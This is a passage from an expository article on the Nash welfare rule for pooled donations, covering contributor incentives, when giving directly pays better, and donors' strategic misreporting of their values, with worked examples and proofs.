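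- Person $i$'s utility rises by the fraction $t$, so the extra weight $\varepsilon$ on its logarithm adds about $\varepsilon t$.
- The old part of the objective, $F$, was at its maximum and the tilt could equally go in reverse, so the first-order effect on $F$ is zero. Only a second-order loss remains, which is half the weighted sum of the squared percentage changes in everyone's utility.

That loss is small if the cuts to other projects are small. Let $H$ be the fraction of the pool that goes to person $i$'s acceptable projects. The other projects lose the fraction $tH/(1-H)$, so everyone's percentage change lies between that loss and a gain of $t$. The changes also average out to zero when weighted by contribution. Numbers with these two properties have a weighted sum of squares of at most $|C|\, t^2 H/(1-H)$. Since every unit on an acceptable project is worth at least 1 to person $i$,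 $H$ is at most $U$, and the net effect of the tilt is at least

$$\varepsilon t - \frac{|C|}{2}\, \frac{U}{1-U}\, t^2$$

The best choice of $t$ makes this $\varepsilon^2 (1-U)/(2U|C|)$. The new optimum must improve the objective by at least as much.

It remains to turn an improvement in the objective into a gain for person $i$. Along the straight line from the old optimum to the new one, the objective is almost exactly a parabola that peaks at the new optimum. A parabola's height at its peak is half of what its initial slope would have produced over the same distance. Moving away from the old optimum cannot raise $F$ to first order, so the initial slope is at most $\varepsilon\, dU/U$, where $dU$ is the change in person $i$'s utility per unit of the pool. Hence

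$$\varepsilon\, \frac{dU}{U} \ge 2 \cdot \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-U)}{2U|C|}$$

which simplifies to $dU \ge \varepsilon(1-U)/|C|$, the bound above. The full proof spends several lemmas on controlling the approximations. Brandl and colleagues tried to get the result more directly by differentiating the condition on scores, without success.

### When giving directly is better

Donors to charity usually have a better alternative than keeping their money, because they can send it to their favourite project themselves. In the two-project example, suppose person 1's unit is already in the pool. The table shows what person 2 gets from giving different amounts, either to the pool or directly to $b$:

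| Amount person 2 gives | Utility if it goes into the pool | Utility if it goes directly to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |

Contributing a full unit to the pool raises person 2's utility by 2, while giving it directly to $b$ would raise it by 3. The difference arises because the rule spends half of person 2's unit on $a$. The first half unit raises person 2's utility by exactly the guaranteed minimum, because the rule spends the whole pool on $a$ until person 2 contributes more than that.

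The opposite is true for person 1. Suppose person 2's unit is in the pool. If person 1 stays out, the pool funds only $b$. Person 1 gains 1 by giving directly to $a$ and 1.5 by joining the pool.

In the compromise example, the pool seems to do better. When only person 2 contributes, all the money goes to $b$ and person 1 gets nothing from it. Giving directly to $a$ brings person 1 a utility of 1.5, while joining brings 2. However, this compares only all-or-nothing choices. Person 1 could also put part of their unit into the pool and give the rest directly to $a$:

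| Person 1 pays into the pool | Person 1 gives directly to $a$ | Utility of person 1 | Utility of person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Person 1 gains a lot from contributing the first half unit, because it moves person 2's money from $b$ to the shared project $x$. Once the whole pool is on $x$, each further unit adds only 1, less than the 1.5 it would add on $a$. So person 1 does best by contributing half a unit.

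The same reasoning applies to person 2, so each person's best contribution is half of the other's. If they keep adjusting, both contributions shrink towards zero and the distribution returns to $a + b$. The Nash welfare rule therefore solves the prisoner's dilemma only if people commit their whole donation to the pool or have no way to give directly. Brandt and colleagues summarise the theorem as holding "even when attractive outside options are available". This is true if those options are worth at most $m_i$ per unit, but a direct gift to a favourite charity can easily be worth more.

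The problem does not always arise. With approval preferences, every acceptable project is a favourite, so the theorem ensures that joining is at least as good as giving directly while the rule divides everyone else's money. A taxpayer who declines to use the *cinque per mille* cannot send the money to a charity instead. Brandl and colleagues suggest that direct giving may matter less for the residents of an apartment block than for donors to charity.

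An employer can also make the pool more attractive by matching contributions to it but not direct gifts. Microsoft's staff donated more than $110 million in 2020, and the company doubled it. If matching money counts as part of the contribution it matches, each unit paid in under a one-for-one match counts as two, and the guarantee rises to $2m_i$. Contributing everything is then at least as good as giving directly for anyone who values their favourite project at no more than twice their least valued acceptable one. In the compromise example, the ratio between these two values is 1.5, so a 50% match would be enough. Person 2 in the two-project example has a ratio of 3 and would need a 200% match to be sure of doing at least as well as by giving directly.

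### Why no efficient rule can promise more

A better rule would guarantee each person the value of their favourite project for every unit they contribute. Brandl and colleagues call this guarantee strong contribution incentive-compatibility and prove that no efficient rule can provide it in general.

Such a rule exists for two people with the preferences in the compromise example. It puts twice the smaller contribution on $x$ and the rest on the larger contributor's pet project. The smaller contributor gains 2 per extra unit contributed, and the larger contributor gains 1.5.

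The trouble begins with a third person. Greger's version of the proof uses these values, with a contribution of 1 from each person:

| | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Value of $c$ | Value of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |

As in the compromise example, an efficient rule can fund at most one of the contributors' pet projects, because moving money from two such projects to $x$ would make every contributor better off.

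When all three contribute, at least two pet projects therefore get nothing, and we can label the people so that $c$ is one of these projects. Before person 3 joins, the pool also funds at most one pet project, so we can label the other two people such that $b$ gets nothing. The strong guarantee entitles person 2 to a utility of at least 1.75 for their unit. They can only get it from $x$, so $x$ must receive at least 1.75.

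Person 3 also likes $x$, so has a utility of at least 1.75 before paying anything. The strong guarantee requires that joining add another 1.75, for a total of at least 3.5. But $c$ gets nothing from the full pool, so all of this utility would have to come from $x$, and the pool contains only 3 units.

The Nash welfare rule puts all three units on $x$ and gives everyone a utility of 3. If person 3 stayed out, the other two would still fund $x$ with 2 units, and person 3 could raise their own utility to 3.75 by giving directly to $c$. One more contributor makes less difference to a compromise that many people already support, so the temptation to benefit from the compromise while funding a personal favorite instead is strongest in large groups.

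This result is closely related to the earlier one that an efficient rule cannot always spend each person's money on their favourite projects. In both cases, efficiency requires funding a compromise that is nobody's favourite. The earlier requirement restricts where the money goes and conflicts with efficiency even with two people. The proof here needs a third person because strong contribution incentive-compatibility allows the money to go anywhere as long as the contributor gains enough.

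### A guarantee in between

The value of the least valued acceptable project is a low standard, and the Nash welfare rule usually exceeds it. From computer experiments, Brandl and colleagues conjecture that it meets a higher one, based on how a person's money is already spent. The conjecture is that an extra contribution of $\varepsilon$ raises their utility by at least as much as $\varepsilon$ would if they divided it among projects in the same proportions as their existing payments. Per unit, that is

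$$R_i = \frac{\sum_x \delta(x)\, u_i(x)^2}{u_i(\delta)}$$

In the two-project example, half of person 2's unit pays for $a$, worth 1 per unit, and half for $b$, worth 3 per unit. So $R_2$ is 2, halfway between 1, which is proven as a guarantee, and 3, which cannot be guaranteed. Person 2's next unit would bring 3.

In his thesis, Greger says a formal proof is pending and lists the question as an open problem. Kroer and Peters do not address strategic behaviour, but suggest that their reformulation of the optimisation problem might lead to a new proof of the original theorem.

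For very small extra contributions, a different tilt in the existing proof is enough to establish the conjecture. Instead of raising all acceptable projects by the same percentage, change each project's funding by the percentage $t\,(u_i(x) - U)$, so that the projects person $i$ values most gain most. This raises person $i$'s utility by the fraction $t(R_i - U)$. The weighted sum of squared changes is at most $|C|\,U(R_i - U)\,t^2$, because averaging over the projects each person pays for can only reduce the spread of the values. The remaining steps are the same as before and give

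$$\frac{dU}{dC_i} \ge \frac{R_i - U}{|C|}$$

so utility grows at a rate of at least $R_i$.

This does not prove the conjecture for large contributions, because $R_i$ can fall as a person pays in more. It falls, for instance, if their early money goes mostly to a favourite and their later money draws other people towards a compromise. When this happens, adding up the small steps gives a weaker result than the conjecture.

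Even if the conjecture is true, the reason to give directly remains. Someone who pays for both their favourite project and one they value less has an $R_i$ below the value of the favourite.

### When a larger contribution costs another project money

All these guarantees depend on projects being able to use more money, because another euro from you cannot help a project that has reached its funding cap.

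Without caps, a contributor can gain more than they pay, and the excess comes from projects that other people like. Greger gives a simple case with approval preferences, in which person 1 approves of $a$, person 2 of $b$, and person 3 of both.

| | Money to $a$ | Money to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each person contributes 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Person 1 contributes 2, the others 1 each | 8/3 | 4/3 |

Person 1 has added one unit, but $a$ gains 7/6. The other sixth comes from person 3, who used to split their unit evenly and now pays 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$. This shift does not hurt person 3, who approves of both projects. Person 2's utility falls from 1.5 to about 1.33, even though they did nothing differently.

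When person 1 contributes more, $b$ can lose only the money that comes from people who are indifferent between the two projects. If person 1 contributes $c$, the rule divides the pool in the ratio $c$ to 1, and $b$ receives $(c+2)/(c+1)$. This approaches 1 as $c$ grows, so $b$ always receives at least what person 2 paid in.

A charity that depends on such people may still object that a donation to another charity has reduced its income. It would have more reason to object under the conditional utilitarian rule. With equal contributions, that rule also gives each project 1.5, but if person 1 adds a single cent, $a$ becomes the more popular project and receives person 3's whole unit, leaving $b$ with 1. Under the Nash welfare rule, a small change in contributions always causes only a small change in people's utilities.

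Brandt and colleagues prove that under Leontief utility, where donors treat projects as complements, a larger contribution cannot reduce any project's funding and no group can gain by contributing less. However, the unit-for-unit guarantee does not hold in this case. Greger notes that a lone donor who values two charities equally has to split each euro between them, so the worse-funded charity, which determines the donor's utility, gains only 50 cents.

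## When misreporting values pays

The guarantees for contributors depend on people reporting their values honestly. Because the Nash welfare rule helps people who get little from the current distribution, a person can sometimes gain by appearing to benefit less than they do. Brandl and colleagues describe the typical lie, in which a person understates the value of a popular project or calls it unacceptable so that the rule spends more on other projects they like.

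### Calling a shared project worthless

In the two-project example, honest reports lead to $1.5a + 0.5b$, with utilities of 1.5 and 3. Suppose person 2 reports $(0, 3)$ instead of $(1, 3)$, claiming that $a$ is worthless to them. If $t$ goes to $a$, the product of reported utilities is $t \times 3(2 - t)$, which peaks at $t = 1$, so the rule chooses $a + b$. Person 2's true utility rises from 3 to 4, and person 1's falls from 1.5 to 1.

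A less blatant lie works almost as well. If person 2 claims to value $b$ eleven times as much as $a$, the rule spends 1.1 on $a$ and person 2 gets 3.8.

Decomposability prevents any further damage. Each person's money goes only to projects that they report as acceptable, and person 1 reports only $a$, so person 1's unit stays on $a$ whatever person 2 reports. Person 2 can withdraw only the half unit that they were contributing to $a$. In general, the core guarantees people who report honestly at least the utility that their own contribution could buy, whatever others report.

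The lie has the same effect as giving person 2's unit directly to $b$. Misreporting therefore matters most in schemes such as the *cinque per mille*, where people cannot take their money elsewhere.

If an organiser can keep people out of projects they claim not to want, some lies no longer benefit the liar. If person 2 were barred from $a$, they would get only 3 from the distribution $a + b$, the same as from reporting honestly. But nobody can bar a donor from caring about a charity, and Aziz and colleagues report in *Fair mixing* that even with such exclusion, people can still manipulate the Nash welfare rule, though not the minimum rule.

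### Exaggeration as a game

In the compromise example, people can gain by exaggerating without calling any project unacceptable. If both report honestly, the rule spends both units on the shared project $x$, and each person gets a utility of 2. Suppose person 2 instead reports a value of 2.5 for their pet project $b$, when the true value is 1.5. The rule then spends $1/3$ on $b$ and $5/3$ on $x$, which gives person 2 a true utility of about 2.17 and person 1 about 1.67. If both exaggerate in this way, the rule spends one unit on each pet project, $a$ and $b$, and each person gets a true utility of 1.5.

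The table gives the true utilities of person 1 and person 2, in that order:

| | Person 2 is honest | Person 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Person 1 is honest** | 2, 2 | 1.67, 2.17 |
| **Person 1 exaggerates** | 2.17, 1.67 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each person does better by exaggerating if the other is honest, but by being honest if the other exaggerates, because a second exaggeration destroys the compromise. There are therefore two Nash equilibria in which one person exaggerates and the other does not. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after two drivers who each want the other to swerve.

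Both of these equilibria are efficient by the true values, since only one pet project receives money. The lie shifts utility from the honest person to the exaggerator and reduces the total from 4 to 3.83.

There is also an equilibrium in which each person exaggerates with probability one half. Both exaggerate a quarter of the time, which produces the wasteful distribution $a + b$. Each person's expected utility in this equilibrium is about 1.83.

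Real ballots would allow more than two reports. If person 1 is honest, person 2 does better by raising the reported value of $b$ towards 3, which brings person 2's true utility close to 2.25 and leaves person 1 with barely more than 1.5. If the reported value exceeds 3, the rule stops funding $x$ and person 2's true utility drops to 1.5.

There is also a worse equilibrium, in which each person reports that only their pet project is acceptable. Person 2's unit then goes to $b$ whatever person 1 reports, so the best person 1 can do is have their own unit spent on $a$. The same reasoning applies to person 2. This gives the same inefficient result as giving separately.

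### Why other efficient rules have the same problem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their values. Brandl and colleagues cite the economist Aanund Hylland, who proved in 1980 that no efficient rule for linear utilities is strategyproof unless it is a dictatorship, where one person's preferences decide how to spend the whole pool. They give this as a reason to set misreporting aside, since efficiency is their main aim.

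The compromise example suggests where the conflict comes from. If both pet projects are worth 1.5 to their supporters, an efficient rule must not fund both. If both are worth 2.5, it must not put everything on $x$, because $a + b$ would be better for both people. An efficient rule therefore has to respond to how strongly people prefer their pet projects, and the only evidence of this is their own reports.

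The theorem holds only when there are at least three projects. With two, a rule could spend each person's money on their favourite. Nobody could gain by lying, and the result would be efficient as long as nobody was indifferent between the projects.

Approval preferences remove differences in strength, but the conflict survives. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Dominik Peters and Christian Stricker proved in 2021 that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing that everyone gets at least something from the distribution. Brandt, in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*, states the theorem for at least four projects and six people. The fairness condition is extremely weak, since one cent on an approved project satisfies it. Three familiar rules each have two of the properties:

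| With approval preferences | Efficient | Strategyproof | Everyone gets something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash welfare rule | Yes | No | Yes |

The conditional utilitarian rule, which sends each person's money to the most widely supported project they approve of, is strategyproof but gives up efficiency. It is strategyproof because a person's report affects other people's money only through each project's total support. Hiding approval of a project can only move that money away from something the person likes, and falsely claiming approval can only attract it to something they don't like. When they report honestly, all of their own money goes to projects they approve of.

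This argument fails once people like some acceptable projects more than others. In the two-project example, the conditional utilitarian rule spends both units on $a$ and gives person 2 a utility of 2. Person 2 could double this to 4 by reporting that $a$ is unacceptable. Under the Nash welfare rule, the same lie would raise their utility by a third.

### Losing money by gaining a supporter

One would expect a project to benefit when another person approves of it. Brandt and colleagues note that for linear utilities any strategyproof rule has this property, called monotonicity, and that the Nash welfare rule lacks it. The following case has six people and a pool of 9:

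| | Contribution | Approves of |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | $a$ |
| Person 2 | 1 | $a$ and $c$ |
| Person 3 | 1 | $a$ and $d$ |
| Person 4 | 2 | $b$ and $c$ |
| Person 5 | 2 | $b$ and $d$ |
| Person 6 | 2 | $b$, $c$ and $d$ |

The rule chooses $3a + 6b$. Now suppose person 1 also approves of $b$. Solving the condition on scores again gives these amounts:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
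| Person 1 approves only of $a$ | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 1 approves of $a$ and $b$ | 1.54 | 5.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Person 1 now gets a lot of utility from $b$, which weakens the case for funding $a$, so $a$ loses almost half of its money. Persons 2 and 3 depended on $a$, and the rule compensates them by funding $c$ and $d$. But the supporters of $b$ like those projects too, so they need $b$ a little less. This indirect effect outweighs the new approval, and $b$ loses about 0.08.

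The loss is small, but the same case also gives person 1 a good reason to lie. If they truly like both $a$ and $b$, they get 7.46 units by reporting honestly and all 9 by hiding their approval of $b$.

### When donors want their causes funded together

These problems depend on projects being substitutes. Brandt and colleagues study donors with Leontief utilities, who want several charities funded together in fixed proportions. If $v_i(x)$ is the importance of charity $x$ to person $i$, then

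$$u_i(\delta) = \min_x \frac{\delta(x)}{v_i(x)}$$

where the minimum covers only charities that matter to that person.

In one example, ten donors give \$30 each. They all care about a charity for a common disease. Each donor also cares, half as much, about a different rare-disease charity that no other donor supports. With linear utilities, the Nash welfare rule gives all \$300 to the common-disease charity. With Leontief utilities, it gives \$50 to that charity and \$25 to each of the ten rare-disease charities.

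If we read the values in the compromise example as Leontief weights, honest reports lead to 0.75 for each pet project and 0.5 for $x$, giving each person a utility of 0.5. If person 2 reports 2.5 for $b$ instead of 1.5, $b$ rises to 1 but $x$ falls to 0.4. This misreport benefits person 2 under linear utilities, but here it lowers their true utility to 0.4, because they have too little of $x$ to benefit from the extra money on $b$.

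Brandt and colleagues prove that misreporting values cannot succeed in this setting, even if a group coordinates it. A charity is critical for a person if it limits their utility, either alone or tied with others. Under the Nash welfare rule, people pay only for charities that are critical for them. This is exactly what makes the distribution a Nash equilibrium of independent giving, and the distribution is the only such equilibrium.

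Now suppose that a lie makes some members of a group better off and none worse off:

1. None of the charities that were critical for the group can have lost money, and those critical for the members who gained must have received more.
2. The group has no extra money to give, so someone outside it must be paying more towards one of these charities.
3. That outsider pays only for charities that are critical for them in the new distribution. This charity has at least as much money as before, so the outsider is no worse off.
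4. The outsider can therefore join the group without spoiling its success. Repeating the argument eventually brings everyone into the group.
5. Every funded charity was critical for someone, so none of them can have lost money and at least one must have gained. This is impossible because the pool has not grown.

The first step fails when utility is linear, because a person can gain even if a project they were paying for loses funding, as long as another project gains enough to make up for it. In the two-project example, person 2 gained because half a unit moved from $a$ to $b$, where it was worth three times as much to them.

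Monotonicity also returns under Leontief utilities, so a charity never loses money when a donor assigns it more importance. But when charities are only partial complements, donors can still benefit from misreporting. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, the Nash welfare rule chooses $3a + 6b + 3c$, which gives each person a utility of 18. If the first person, who cares equally about $a$ and $b$, claims to value $a$ three times as much as $b$, the distribution becomes $4.5a + 4.5b + 3c$. Their utility rises to 20.25, and the other person's falls to 13.5.

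The guarantee also requires that donors really have Leontief preferences. A donor who would accept less money for one charity in exchange for more for another may still gain by lying, even if the organiser applies the Leontief formula to the ballots.

### Limits on the gain from lying

With linear utilities, misreporting under the Nash rule can at most double a person's utility. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove this for equal contributions in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, and a short argument from proportional fairness extends it to unequal ones.

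Let $\delta$ be the distribution when person $i$ is honest and $\delta'$ the distribution when they lie. Let $R$ be the ratio of their true utility under $\delta'$ to that under $\delta$. For every other person $j$, let $r_j = u_j(\delta)/u_j(\delta')$. Each distribution is the best one for the values reported at the time, so proportional fairness gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} C_j r_j \le |C|, \qquad \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{C_j}{r_j} + C_i R \le |C|$$

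A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives $2(|C| - C_i) + C_i R \le 2|C|$, which simplifies to $R \le 2$.

Some lies come close to this limit. Aziz and colleagues constructed a family of cases, one of which has 20 people who contribute 1 each. Nine approve only of $x$, eight approve of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and each of the other three approves of $x$ and a different one of the $y$ projects. If everyone reports honestly, $x$ gets about 11.4 and each $y$ project about 2.9, so the person who approves of $x$ and $y_1$ has a utility of about 14.3. If that person hides their approval of $x$, they seem to depend on $y_1$ alone, so the rule stops funding $y_2$ and $y_3$ and gives 9 to $y_1$, while $x$ still gets 11. The liar approves of both funded projects, so their utility rises to 20, a gain of 40%. In larger cases in this family, the gain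 approaches 100%.

No rule that satisfies average fair share has a limit lower than a doubling on the gain from misreporting. The minimum rule and the maximum payment rule have no fixed limit, because the possible gain grows with the number of projects under the first and with the number of people under the second.

### Do private values and large groups prevent lying?

A common reply is that people do not know one another's values and that a single ballot hardly matters in a large group. Uncertainty does make exaggeration risky. In the compromise example, reporting 2.5 for $b$ raises person 2's utility to 2.17 if person 1 values their own pet project at 1.5. If person 1 values it at 1.8, the same report leaves the compromise unfunded and person 2's utility drops to 1.5.

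Suppose person 2 knows only that person 1's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and expects person 1 to report it honestly. Then any exaggeration that changes the outcome lowers person 2's expected utility. But if person 2's pet project were instead worth 1.8 to them, reporting 2.6 would raise their expected utility from 2 to about 2.11. So uncertainty discourages some people from exaggerating, but not others.

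Larger groups can make lying safer. In the ten-person version of the compromise, each person's pet project is worth 1.5 to them alone and $x$ is worth 1 to everyone. If all ten are honest, $x$ receives the whole pool and each person gets 10. If one person falsely calls $x$ unacceptable, their unit goes to their pet project while the other nine still fund $x$, so the liar gets 9 + 1.5 = 10.5. The lie adds 0.5 as long as at least two other people honestly support $x$, and the liar needs to know nothing else about the others.

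That gain shrinks as a share of total utility as the group grows, but it remains half a unit of utility for each unit the liar contributes. If people can choose only between honesty and this lie, no equilibrium has more than two honest people. In an equilibrium with two honest people and eight liars, the honest people get 2 each and the liars get 3.5 each, whereas everyone would get 10 if all were honest.

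Aziz and colleagues tested groups of 10 to 100 people with ten projects, using three models to generate random approvals and 1,000 cases for each combination of group size and model. With 100 people, someone could gain by lying in almost every case. The largest gain available to anyone averaged between 11% and 18%, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 20% in groups of ten. In one model, the average was slightly higher with 100 people than with ten.

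These figures describe the best-placed person in each group, who knows every other ballot and tries every possible lie, so most people would gain less. The researchers kept the groups small partly because the simulations require a lot of computation and partly because they expect a single voter's effect to become negligible in large groups. The simulations do not show what happens with thousands of contributors, or how many real donors would look for a profitable lie, although marking down a project that everyone else already supports takes little skill.
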